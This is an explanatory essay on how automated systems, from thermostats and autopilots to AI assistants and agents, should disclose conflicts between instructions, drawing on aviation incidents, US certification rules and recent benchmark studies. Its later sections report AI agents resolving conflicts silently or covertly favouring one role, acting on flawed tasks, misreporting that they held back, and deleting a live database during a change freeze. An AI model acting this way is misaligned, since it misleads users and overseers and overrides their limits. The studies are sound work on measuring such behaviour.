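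Suppose a calendar assistant has to move one of two clashing meetings. Correcting a wrong choice saves the user ten minutes of rearranging, an alert leads to a correction 80% of the time when one is needed, and reading the alert takes 15 seconds. If one user in five would have moved the other meeting, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 minutes, more than six times the reading time, so the assistant should announce its choice. If only one user in 100 would have, the benefit is 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds, and a log entry is enough. The two are equal when the chance of disagreement is *c* / (*rL*) = 0.25 / (0.8 × 10), or about 3%.

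With these values, the original detector is worth having even though only 9% of its alerts matter. The expected benefit of each alert is about 0.7 minutes. Announcing all 10,000 conflicts without a detector would take 2,500 minutes of users' time and save them 800. With the detector, the alerts take 271 minutes and save 760.

That result depends on users still responding. If *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the alerts save only 190 minutes and are no longer worth the interruption. Designers therefore cannot treat *r* as fixed when they add alerts.

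Suppose a designer adds 1,000 alerts about another kind of conflict, 4% of which matter. Each alert passes the test when judged separately, with an expected benefit of 0.32 minutes. But if the extra interruptions reduce *r* from 0.8 to 0.7 for every alert, the total net benefit falls from about 489 minutes to 424. Norman's complaint about alarms on individual instruments fits this pattern, because alarms that can each seem justified become a nuisance together.

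The test also assumes that users would learn nothing from a log or display. If some would have noticed the problem there, *r* should count only the additional corrections that the interruption produces. For a conflict with a 5% chance of mattering, an alert with *r* = 0.8 is worth 0.4 minutes. If half of those corrections would have happened without the alert, its value drops to 0.2 minutes, and the system should not interrupt.

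Asking before acting is harder to justify than announcing afterwards, because it also delays the action, and language models can waste users' time with unnecessary questions. But it may be the only useful option when a mistake is irreversible. If an email assistant announces that it has sent a confidential file to the wrong person, the user can do almost nothing to correct the mistake, so *r* is close to zero.

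Delaying an announcement can reduce *c*, but the user may then learn of the problem too late to correct it. A notice about tomorrow's calendar can wait until the user finishes a call. The pilots Pizziol describes were busy entering a controller's instructions when the autopilot began climbing towards other traffic. An immediate alert would have interrupted them at a bad time, but an alert a few minutes later would have been useless.

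### What the rule leaves out

The rule values an announcement only for the correction it might prompt now. But people also learn from feedback, as Norman points out, so the first announcement can be worth much more than the tenth. Suppose a resident has only a 1% chance of wanting to leave the energy programme on a given evening. Using the same figures as for the calendar, the chance to correct the temperature makes the announcement worth 0.08 minutes, which is too little to justify the interruption. But if the announcement also saves the resident ten seconds of puzzling over the cold room on each of the next five evenings, its value rises to about 0.9 minutes. The thermostat should therefore explain the cap the first time and only show it on the display after that.

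This approach works less well when conflicts are rare, because a user may forget the explanation before the next one occurs. It also fails when someone else uses the thermostat, because that person may never have seen the message another resident dismissed.

Consent is a separate reason to disclose. If a system predicts with certainty that the user would have made the same choice, *p* is zero and the rule never justifies an announcement. But people can reasonably want to know that someone else limited their heating, even if they would have agreed to it, because predicting their agreement is not the same as getting it. Users can consent to silence in advance, for example by turning off notices about a cap they have already accepted. That permission should not cover a new cap with different terms.

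The rule as worked above counts only the user's time. Horvitz likewise defines the value of an action by its value to the user. In a hospital, the clinician bears the interruption while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed danger, so a system that balanced only the clinician's gains and losses would send too few alerts. The people killed in the two BlueCruise crashes were in other cars. Designers can include other people in *L*, but they then have to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent a death. A very large *L* could justify an alert for almost any remote risk, and so many alerts would reduce *r* for the serious ones.

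Estimating *p* is also difficult. Designers can estimate it from how often users reverse a resolution, but users cannot reverse one they never noticed. If a thermostat silently enforces a cap, its designers might see no complaints and conclude that nobody minds. To find out, they could announce a random sample of the conflicts that the rule would log without announcing, and count how many users then choose something else. This would interrupt some people unnecessarily, but without it, users would reverse few resolutions because they hadn't noticed them, and the low reversal rate would seem to justify keeping the system silent.

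An estimate that is accurate on average can be wrong in a particular home. The thermostat may calculate a low *p* in the house with the undetected newborn because residents usually accept 19 °C. Because it has missed the newborn, it applies a cap that is inappropriate there and is also less likely to announce it. A designer can partly compensate by having the system announce certain kinds of conflict regardless of the estimate, such as any in which it overrides a person's direct command in a way that could injure someone.

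## What should an alert about a resolved conflict say, and how?

A designer who decides that a thermostat should announce the energy programme's cap must also decide what the message says, when it arrives, whether the resident sees, hears or feels it, and how long it stays. A poor choice on any of these can mean that the alert interrupts the resident without helping. The Royal Majesty's receiver gave a correct signal, but only for one second, and many of the 747 pilots did not act on a correct label.

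### What the message says

One proposal is that the alert should state which instructions conflicted, which one prevailed, what the system is now doing, and how to reverse it. For the thermostat, the alert might read: "You set 21 °C, but your energy programme limits heating to 19 °C. The programme has priority, so the target is now 19 °C. Press Leave to opt out tonight."

The first three parts rule out wrong guesses, such as a broken dial or a weak boiler, that the resident might make if the thermostat gave no alert. The last part tells the resident what they can do about the cold.

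The proposal works well for the MD-88 incident. A message that the new climb rate had cancelled the 5,000-foot limit, and that the captain could set the limit again, would have corrected his belief in time to act. The proposal works less well for Nagoya, where switching off the autopilots did not bring the stabiliser back. A message about reversing a resolution should therefore also include anything the reversal will not undo.

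The four parts also omit how long the resolution will last, so the end of the cap could still surprise the resident. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends displays that let people predict what automation will do next, so the message should add "until 8 p.m., then 21 °C".

A message can also describe the conflict accurately when the system has misread the situation, as the thermostat's would in the house with the undetected newborn. Under the same heuristics, displays should help people notice such errors, for example by showing which data the automation is using. If the Lion Air crew had seen a message that a sensor was measuring a steep angle, they could have checked that reading against their other instruments. The thermostat could state that its limit is set for a household of healthy adults.

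These additions all make the message longer, and an experiment with drivers suggests that what the message says matters as well as how much it says. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a Stanford driving simulator. The car braked by itself for obstacles such as debris or a pedestrian in the road. One group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", while a fourth heard no message.

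Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing the action was worse than hearing no message, unless the reason came with it. Drivers who heard only the reason drove no differently from those who heard no message.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which was still their job. The message may also have left them wondering why the car was braking. The experiment did not test either explanation.

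The message that gave both the action and the reason was the safest, but drivers felt worst after hearing it. They felt best after hearing the reason alone. Koo and colleagues think the longer message gave people too much to process. At about 150 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, its seven words take nearly three seconds, but the alert came only about a second before the braking. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both when safety is critical and the reason alone otherwise.

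The result needs some caution because each group had only 16 drivers, all aged 18 to 27, and only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions, differed significantly. That difference may be due to chance, although the gap between these two groups was large. None of the messages described a conflict with the driver's own command or explained how to reverse the car's action.

Still, a designer with room for only a few words should hesitate before cutting the reason. Like "Car is braking", "Heating to 19 °C" describes the action and leaves the resident to work out the cause. A resident at a thermostat has time to read several sentences, but a driver or pilot may need the action and reason at once, with other details on a screen they can open later.

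### When it arrives

The voice in Koo and colleagues' experiment spoke before the car acted, which may matter for trust. According to DBusiness, University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased people's trust in a self-driving car only if they came before the car acted. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said that explanations afterwards "don't seem to do much". Even if a late message doesn't increase trust, it can still help someone reverse a decision or understand the next one.

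A system can warn people in advance only about conflicts it can predict. The thermostat has the cap's start and end times, so it can warn the resident that afternoon. On the MD-88, the conflict began the moment the captain turned the wheel, which left no time for a warning beforehand.

Prediction might also prevent some conflicts. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers and considered prediction a promising way to keep displays simple. If a system can prevent most conflicts, fewer need explaining on its display. However, they doubted that prediction could replace mode displays, because it requires detailed models of the machine, its user and the surroundings. Prediction is more practical in a storage hall with few people than in mixed traffic.

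When a conflict can't be predicted or avoided, the system can interrupt at once or let the person choose the moment. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* discusses a 1999 study by McFarlane that compared these approaches. People who were interrupted at once dealt with the new matter promptly but made more errors in the task they had been doing. People who could negotiate the timing were most accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. A phone badge, which lets people choose when to respond, would suit a conflict over a heating cap but not one that needs an answer within seconds.

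People can sensibly choose when to respond to a signal only if it gives them some idea of its importance. Sarter describes alarms that indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under heavy workload, operators made better decisions about when to respond with these alarms than with ones that were simply on or off. She argues that people should be able to notice and judge a signal while continuing their other work, without looking straight at it.

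### Which sense it uses

A pilot has to look straight at the flight mode annunciator to read it. In a study published in 1999, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether a vibration on the wrist would work better. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes the experiment, in which 21 flight instructors flew a simulator. When the automation changed its status by itself, a third of them received only the usual visual indications, a third only a vibration, and a third both.

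The pilots with only visual alerts noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots who felt a vibration also responded faster, usually by about one second. In one case they took about two seconds, compared with five for the pilots with only visual alerts.

Mark Nikolic and Sarter then tried two signals that pilots could catch in peripheral vision. One was a more conspicuous version of the annunciator, and the other was a strip across the bottom of both monitors. *Peripheral visual feedback* (2001) reported that both produced higher detection rates and faster responses than the ordinary display, and that neither interfered with other visual tasks more than the ordinary display did.

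Vibrations had a greater advantage over peripheral visual signals when pilots were busiest. In the hardest condition, where pilots had to manage the automation while watching for changes, those who felt vibrations still detected almost every change, while those with visual signals missed a considerable number. Sarter attributes this partly to the background, since a follow-up study found that people missed more of the visual signals when they appeared among moving objects of a similar colour, as they usually would on modern cockpit screens. Neither type of signal made pilots worse at following their flight path or noticing traffic.

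Both types of signal could also convey a little information. The peripheral signals used different colours for two kinds of change, and pilots misidentified one of 576. The vibrations were on the inner or outer wrist, and pilots misidentified seven of 168, or about 4%. Telling two signals apart is much simpler than learning which instruction has lost priority.

These experiments probably show the signals at their best. The pilots knew that detecting changes was part of the task, whereas in service they might go weeks without a vibration before an unexpected mode change triggered one. The touch experiment had only seven pilots in each group. Some pilots missed vibrations when they were using the arm with the device on it, and Ohio State University notes that an aircraft's own vibration could hide the signal.

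A more noticeable signal may also be more disruptive. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five designs for large screens. Colour, even when animated, was less effective than movement, and people sometimes missed notifications. They missed none when the design used a pulsating box, concentric circles or a change in the background's opacity, but of these three, only the pulsating box was not intrusive.

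The review by Dönmez Özkan and colleagues shows that it is hard to choose one sense for alerts in every setting. Pilots in one study rejected sound as the main channel, and cockpit noise makes sound less effective. Touch alerts let drivers keep their eyes on the road but can become annoying. In one study, signals through the steering wheel made drivers respond worse. In another, a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel was not enough to convey the car's mode.

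Most of the displays in the review used words or icons on a screen, with no common vocabulary across cars, robots and aircraft. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues concluded that many displays were too simple for the systems they represented, but that adding detail risked overloading users. They found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. The research they reviewed therefore contains little evidence on whether a signal that works well in an hour-long experiment becomes tiresome within a month.

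### How long it stays

People who are away when a chime sounds will miss it, but they can read a text alert later. The disadvantage of text is that people put off dealing with it. In a 1999 study by Latorella that Sarter discusses, people took longer to start an interrupting task when the interruption was visual, since they could come back to it later.

A designer can combine the two, using a brief sound to draw attention and a line of text that stays visible while the resolution is in force. Joint Activity Design Heuristics likewise recommends clear notice of a mode change and a permanently visible indication of the current mode. The resident should be able to mute the sound without removing the text, because someone else may come home and wonder why the room is cold.

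The lasting indication should be visible text. On the MD-88, "NO ALT LIMIT" would have been easier to notice than a missing "ALT". The text should disappear when the conflict ends, since an outdated notice is misleading, but a log can keep the explanation for a resident who asks at nine o'clock why the house was cold at seven.

### What US aircraft rules require

US certification rules for large aircraft make some of these choices mandatory. Section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers autopilots and related systems, requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions. (A reversion is a change to another mode, usually a more basic one, when the automation cannot continue in the current one.) The position of a selector switch is not an acceptable indication under this section.

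A switch shows what somebody requested, which may differ from what the system is doing. The thermostat's dial can point to 21 °C while the heating's actual target is 19 °C. Pressing a button may only arm a mode that becomes active minutes later, and the automation can leave a mode without moving any switch. The switches on Degani's cruise control also didn't show what the system was doing.

Section 25.1329 also requires a visual and audible warning when the autopilot disengages. It prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew push against it, as happened at Nagoya.

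Section 25.1322 ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and respond.

| Alert | When the crew must know | When they must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses. All alerts must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do. They must remain detectable and understandable when several alerts occur together, and disappear when the problem ends. Designers must minimise false and nuisance alerts.

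Section 25.1302 applies more broadly to equipment the crew use. Where the equipment's behaviour matters to their work, it must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene. They must also be able to see how their actions affect the aircraft when safety depends on it.

None of the three sections explicitly requires a display to explain why a mode changed or which instruction lost priority. A label such as "VNAV SPD" shows the mode but not the reason for the change. The rules also apply mainly to new designs, so many aircraft in service meet earlier versions of them.

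### Four messages for one thermostat

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics* ranks displays by how assertive they are. The scale runs from showing nothing, through displaying, highlighting and recommending, to interrupting until the user responds, stopping work and taking control. Designers should use the least assertive level that works, because a misleading message causes more harm when it is harder to ignore.

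This advice needs adapting for conflicting instructions. A thermostat that silently overrides the dial ranks lowest on the scale for what it displays but highest for what it does, so a designer who judged only the display might approve of its restraint. The heuristics are also provisional. Their authors revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, eight people and then thirteen, and say that researchers still need to test how well they work in practice.

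The messages below are for the evening when the resident sets 21 °C during the cap. The first three apply if the programme has priority, and the fourth lets the resident decide.

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| Silent, with a log entry | "6:30 p.m. Dial set to 21 °C. Energy programme limit: 19 °C until 8 p.m. Programme has priority. Heating to 19 °C, then to 21 °C from 8 p.m. To leave an event, open Energy settings." |
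| Displayed | "Energy programme limit: 19 °C until 8 p.m., then 21 °C" |
| Announced, with a chime | "Your energy programme limits heating to 19 °C until 8 p.m. You set 21 °C, so the heating will go to 19 °C now and 21 °C at 8 p.m. To heat to 21 °C now and lose tonight's discount, press Leave." |
| Asked | "Your energy programme limits heating to 19 °C until 8 p.m. Stay in tonight's event, or leave it, lose the discount and heat to 21 °C? If you don't answer by 6:35 p.m., the heating will go to 19 °C." |

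The log entry fits a household that has already accepted this cap and turned off notices about it. It can include all the details because only someone looking for an explanation will read it. It would be a poor choice on the first evening, when the resident doesn't know there is anything to look up.

The displayed notice suits later evenings, once the resident knows about the programme. Unlike a leaf symbol, it shows the cause in words. It also shows the next temperature, so the change at eight o'clock doesn't surprise the resident. Pressing the notice could open the option to leave the programme.

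The announcement is appropriate for the first cap, or for one with new terms, when the resident is at the dial. It gives the reason first because some people will read only the first sentence.

A question is appropriate when the thermostat can't determine whether the resident would prefer warmth or the discount, and the resident is there to answer. The question has to state what the resident would give up with each choice and what will happen if nobody responds. It should offer only choices that exist, so if the household could not leave the event that evening, the thermostat should announce that limit instead of asking.

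## Do AI assistants tell users when instructions conflict?

Unlike a thermostat, which shows messages its designer wrote in advance, an AI assistant built on a language model composes its own replies. It can therefore explain any conflict it recognises without a chime or special display. Whether it does depends on its training, its instructions and the information its tools return.

### Where an assistant's instructions come from

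When a pupil types a question into a tutoring company's chat window, the language model usually also receives instructions from the company. These come before the conversation, in a text called the *system prompt*, which the pupil normally cannot see. The model's maker has also trained it to follow certain rules. The assistant may have stored preferences from earlier conversations, and it may read web pages, emails and files that contain instructions written by strangers.

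An *instruction hierarchy* ranks these sources. Typically the maker's rules come first, then those of the company running the service (the *operator* or *developer*), then the user's requests. Text in a web page or file has no authority of its own. This is a fixed-priority rule, like the one that puts the energy programme's cap above the resident's dial. Suppose the tutoring company tells its assistant to give hints but never full solutions, and a pupil asks for the full solution. The hierarchy gives priority to the company's instruction, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should tell the pupil about it.

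Most research on the instruction hierarchy tests whether models obey the higher-ranked source. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from conflicts between instructions of equal authority, where nothing specifies which one takes priority. A user who asks for a report of under 300 words that covers twelve topics in detail may create such a conflict without noticing. The assistant then has to drop one requirement, compromise between them or ask the user.

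Both kinds of conflict differ from ambiguity and from missing information, but studies of AI agents often test all of them together.

| Problem | Request | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Book me a room at the Grand" | Which date the assistant assumed |
| Ambiguity | "Book the hotel by the station", where there are two | Which hotel it chose |
| Conflict | "Book the Grand, and spend no more than £80", where rooms start at £120 | Which instruction it did not follow |

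More information from the user can fully solve the first two problems. In the third, the user has already said exactly what they want but has to give something up.

### Models that detect a conflict may not mention it

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested conflicts between instructions of equal priority within a single request. They started with 100 writing and planning tasks, used GPT-4o to add detailed requirements and contradictions, and had people check the results. One request was for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

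The researchers first asked models whether each request contained a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. They then gave models conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but flagged the conflict in only 45% of cases, made up of 36% where it asked the user what to do and 9% where it chose a resolution, explained it and carried on.

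Failure to recognise the conflict cannot explain most of this silence. When a request contained more than two conflicts, Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, almost always detected conflict but usually answered without mentioning it.

The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when the instructions contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% of cases with five or six. Users may be most likely to overlook a single contradiction in a long request, so a comment might have helped most in the cases where these models were least likely to make one.

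The models also tended to follow whichever conflicting requirement came later in the request, similar to the thermostat's "latest command wins" rule. This suits a user who adds a correction at the end, but works badly for someone who writes a careful request and then pastes in an old list of formatting rules. Either user may not realise that the order mattered.

### Asking models to look for conflicts

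One possible remedy is to tell the model to check for conflicts and ask about any it finds. In one study, He and colleagues tried this with four models, using 100 requests with one conflict and 100 with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the extra instruction | Asked about a real conflict, with it | Asked needlessly when there was no conflict, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
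| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the extra instruction, the models hardly ever asked questions and never asked needless ones. Adding it made them ask too many. The share of needless questions would be higher in ordinary use, where most requests probably contain no conflict. If one request in ten contained a conflict, only 21% of GPT-4o's questions and 30% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's would concern a real one. If one in 100 did, the shares would fall to about 2% and 4%. People might then start dismissing the questions without reading them, as can happen with hospital alerts.

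Asking is also the most demanding form of disclosure. He and colleagues rate it as the best response because it leaves the user in control. But when the text is short and easy to revise, an assistant could write the five-sentence email and add a line saying that it ignored the ten-sentence requirement. If the assistant is mistaken, the user spends a few seconds reading the note but still has an email, which they wouldn't have if it had asked instead.

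All four of these models are now old, and Anthropic has released several successors to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. The gap between detecting a conflict and mentioning it still matters, because a model that gets better at detecting conflicts will not necessarily mention them more often.

### Taking a side

A user can spot contradictions over sentence counts by rereading the request and checking the answer. Lee and colleagues studied conflicts that are harder to spot, in which the system prompt gave a model two opposed roles. One pair combined a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible with a seller who wants the highest price. Another combined an analyst who reports every number with someone who explains things without figures. The study used eight such pairs, each with 20 tasks. The prompt gave the roles equal standing and no rule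 for choosing between them.

The study tested five small to mid-sized models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the models were asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, 72% of their answers acknowledged a conflict. When they carried out tasks, only 22% of answers stated that the roles conflicted, another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% mentioned neither. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers acknowledged the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely mentioned it during tasks.

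| How the model handled the two roles | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Followed mainly one role | 45% |
| Blended them into one answer | 30% |
| Answered from each role in turn | 23% |
| Declined, or asked which role to follow | 2% |

Lee and colleagues also scored how far each answer leaned towards either role. Of the blended answers, 35% leaned towards one role. Including the answers that openly followed one role, at least 55% of all answers favoured one role over the other.

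Which role the models favoured depended on the subject. In the buyer and seller tasks, 48% of answers mainly took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. Among answers that seemed to compromise, 62% still leaned towards the buyer. In the analyst and plain speaker tasks, 45% of the apparent compromises leaned towards plain language. The digit counts support this, as the models used far fewer numbers than when they had only the analyst's role.

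When an assistant resolves conflicting instructions without telling the user, an answer that appears balanced is more misleading than an openly one-sided one. Readers can allow for the slant in advice written entirely from a buyer's point of view, but they have less reason to check whether advice that discusses both sides weighs them equally.

Models more often answered from each role in turn when the prompt named the two roles separately, and more often took one side when it merged the descriptions without naming the roles. This change in wording affected how the conflict appeared in the answer almost nine times as much as ordinary rephrasing did. An operator could therefore reword a prompt to make an assistant seem more even-handed without changing which way its advice leaned.

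The prompts may also have discouraged disclosure. The model had instructions to answer as a single person or from a "single, combined identity", and reporting a contradiction would have meant stepping out of that role. The difference between 72% and 22% therefore partly reflects how well the model followed those instructions. An assistant with conflicting rules but no character to maintain might mention the conflict more often.

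Another language model did the scoring, and the results depended somewhat on which model was used. A second judge produced a similar figure for how often models took sides, but it classed 54% of the apparent compromises as leaning toward one side, compared with 35% for the first judge. The evidence that hidden leaning occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how often it occurs.

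### Newer models differ by maker

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer, more capable models on 86 everyday tasks from 17 domains, including household maintenance, and ran each task three times. The models could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. A language model then classified how each model handled situations including requirements that could not all be met.

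GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, although some of their smaller versions did not. Qwen models often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear, and Google's models did so even more often. Failure to disclose conflicts is therefore not inevitable in language models.

Song and colleagues classified missing information separately and found a similar pattern. Most GPT and Claude models included their assumptions in their responses, while Qwen and Google models often left them out. Without that information, a traveller who relies on buses might book accommodation before discovering that the assistant's itinerary assumes a car.

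These findings come from multi-step tasks in which the user could reply, so they are not directly comparable with the ConInstruct percentages. The classifier also agreed with the majority of human annotators in only about 84% of cases. But the differences between models were stable, since a profile built from half the tasks matched the same model's profile on the other half about 90% of the time.

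Asking an assistant whether it discloses conflicts is not a reliable way to find out. Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about their own habits, including what they do when they cannot meet all of a user's requirements. Across the whole questionnaire, the models' answers matched their most common behaviour 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

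Operators may also struggle to add the habit. The researchers told two Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour each showed least often. On average, this raised the frequency of the requested behaviour from about 3% to just over 20%. The instruction to use decorative symbols worked almost every time, but instructions about handling missing information had little or no effect. Training the smaller Gemma model on examples from Claude Opus 5 barely moved its overall profile towards Claude's. He and colleagues got a much stronger response from their single, specific instruction, so the result may depend on the model and on how narrow the request is.

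### When the assistant acts first

A user can discard a poor answer, but an agent may already have sent an email, moved money or changed files. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 reported incidents involving AI systems. In one from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database although the company's founder had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then accurately reported that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze", but the report came too late to prevent the loss.

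Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents hold back when a task is flawed. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair had a sound version and a version with a single flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. An agent got credit for a pair only if it carried out the sound version and held back on the flawed one. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that acted at random could score no more than 25%.

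Averaging the published scores of the 17 models gives the following results for five of the eight kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | Average share of pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 67% |
| The instruction leaves out a detail | 51% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 39% |
| The instruction contains conflicting requirements | 33% |
| The agent's sources contradict each other | 28% |

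The agents handled conflicting requirements worse than missing or ambiguous ones, and their scores were not much better than chance. They could do the work, since they completed 90% of the tasks in this group when the requirements were sound, but they held back on only 41% when the requirements conflicted.

Claude Opus 4.7 handled 69% of these pairs correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%, while no other model exceeded 44%. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 scored 44%, GPT-5.4 19% and GPT-5.5 41%. Each group had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once, so small differences mean little.

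In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models reported the contradiction only after cancelling the flight. By then the user had no seat and could do little with the information. The models should have checked whether rebooking was possible before cancelling.

Across all eight kinds of flaw, agents held back and explained themselves in 60% of the flawed tasks. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask. This silent refusal is less dangerous than acting, but a user may assume that the work is done or that the agent has crashed. In 20%, the agents went ahead without warning. In 3%, they acted and then claimed to have held back, which is worse than silence because it gives the user a reason not to check.

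When the flaw emerged only while the agent was working, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the evidence. The Boeing 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing had a comparable problem, though the causes may be quite different in people and language models.

The agents were also no more cautious when a mistake would have changed something than when they only had to write a report. Designers who want extra care before irreversible actions may therefore need to build it into the surrounding software, for instance by making the email program always require confirmation.

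### What the tools reveal

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied the related problem of user instructions based on beliefs that the records contradict. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel "the" reservation for Sophia Silva when two customers have that name. This request is ambiguous rather than in conflict with another instruction, but the agent has the same choice of whether to act, ask the user or tell the user about the problem.

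When the search listed both reservations, six of 36 earlier agents cancelled a reservation in more than half of their runs, compared with 23 when it showed one reservation and a note that there were two matches. The information was available in both formats, but the second required the agent to open another record.

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better. They opened the second record every time the search mentioned it, and they never cancelled either reservation. This is the clearest sign that the failures of older agents may not last. But when the search returned only the first match without mentioning another, the same models acted in at least 93% of runs. They could hardly warn the user about the second reservation, because the search results didn't include it.

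Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on a doubtful assumption only if it has checked the assumption, asked the user, or told the user while the action can still be undone. The last option would save users many interruptions. For example, an agent could archive a folder, mention that it contained one file, and offer to restore it.

The researchers tested this option once, giving 13 earlier agents a way to reverse the action. Agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user about that match in no more than half of those runs. Being able to reverse an action doesn't help much if the user doesn't know there is a reason to.

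An agent may also break a rule it was never given. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, then removed parts of the instructions or made them ambiguous. The results below are for the *constraints*, the rules about what the agent may do or which data it may use.

| State of the constraints | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
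|---|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| Ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Missing | 78% | 5% | 0% |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task broke a rule. This result is partly due to the method, since the researchers judged the agents by rules they had withheld. Still, a user could receive a finished file that looks right but doesn't show that the agent used data it should not have touched. The agent can't report a conflict with a rule it has never received, so disclosure can't replace stating the rule.

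Agents could have asked what they were allowed to do, but seldom did. How often they asked depended more on the *harness*, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools, than on the model. With one harness, agents asked for clarification in about 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9–11% for the other three. Two products built on the same model could therefore differ considerably in how much they tell their users.

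### Twenty students and an unseen draft

None of these benchmarks measures how people feel about an agent that acts without checking. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send emails. Each student spent about 45 minutes having it find a deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission.

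On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*. They distinguish it from automation surprise because the students mostly understood that OpenClaw had sent the email. Many also thought the email was adequate, but they wished the agent had asked first. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

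That student's complaint shows how difficult it can be to identify a conflict. The student told the agent to write and send the email, but also expected to see the draft and never said so. The agent received only one instruction and followed it. An assistant that reports only contradictions between stated instructions would have found nothing to report.

The schedule task was closer to an ordinary automation surprise. OpenClaw planned the two days as requested but also saved the schedule in a new file, which eight students were surprised to find. A terminal window beside the chat showed the agent's file operations, so the students may well have missed the change when it appeared there. One student complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" the file. Mentioning it in one line of the reply would have been enough, whereas the email called for a preview before the agent sent it.

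The students' wish for approval was lowest when the task was choosing a file for a graded assignment, even though a wrong choice could have had more serious consequences than a clumsy email. OpenClaw only recommended a file, and the students could check it before submitting anything, whereas the email was irreversible and reached somebody else. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and reaching other people matter more than the stakes, although their tasks differed in too many ways to separate the effects.

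The sample was small, all the participants were comfortable with computers, and the messages and files were invented. The students were also new to agents of this kind. People who have used one for months might find previews tiresome, or might insist on them after a bad experience.

### What developers' policies ask for

In most of the tests described so far, the same person wrote both conflicting instructions. In a commercial service, the user often cannot see the operator's instructions. A pupil whose AI tutor keeps giving hints cannot tell whether the company forbade full solutions, the model's maker forbade them, or the tutor does not know the answer.

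OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how their models should handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. The first draft, from 2024, includes a maths tutor much like the one above. The user tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and the recommended reply suggests solving it together, step by step. That reply follows the developer's rule but doesn't tell the user that the rule exists. Later versions put more emphasis on being honest with users about what the assistant is and isn't doing, but still let it keep the developer's instructions confidential.

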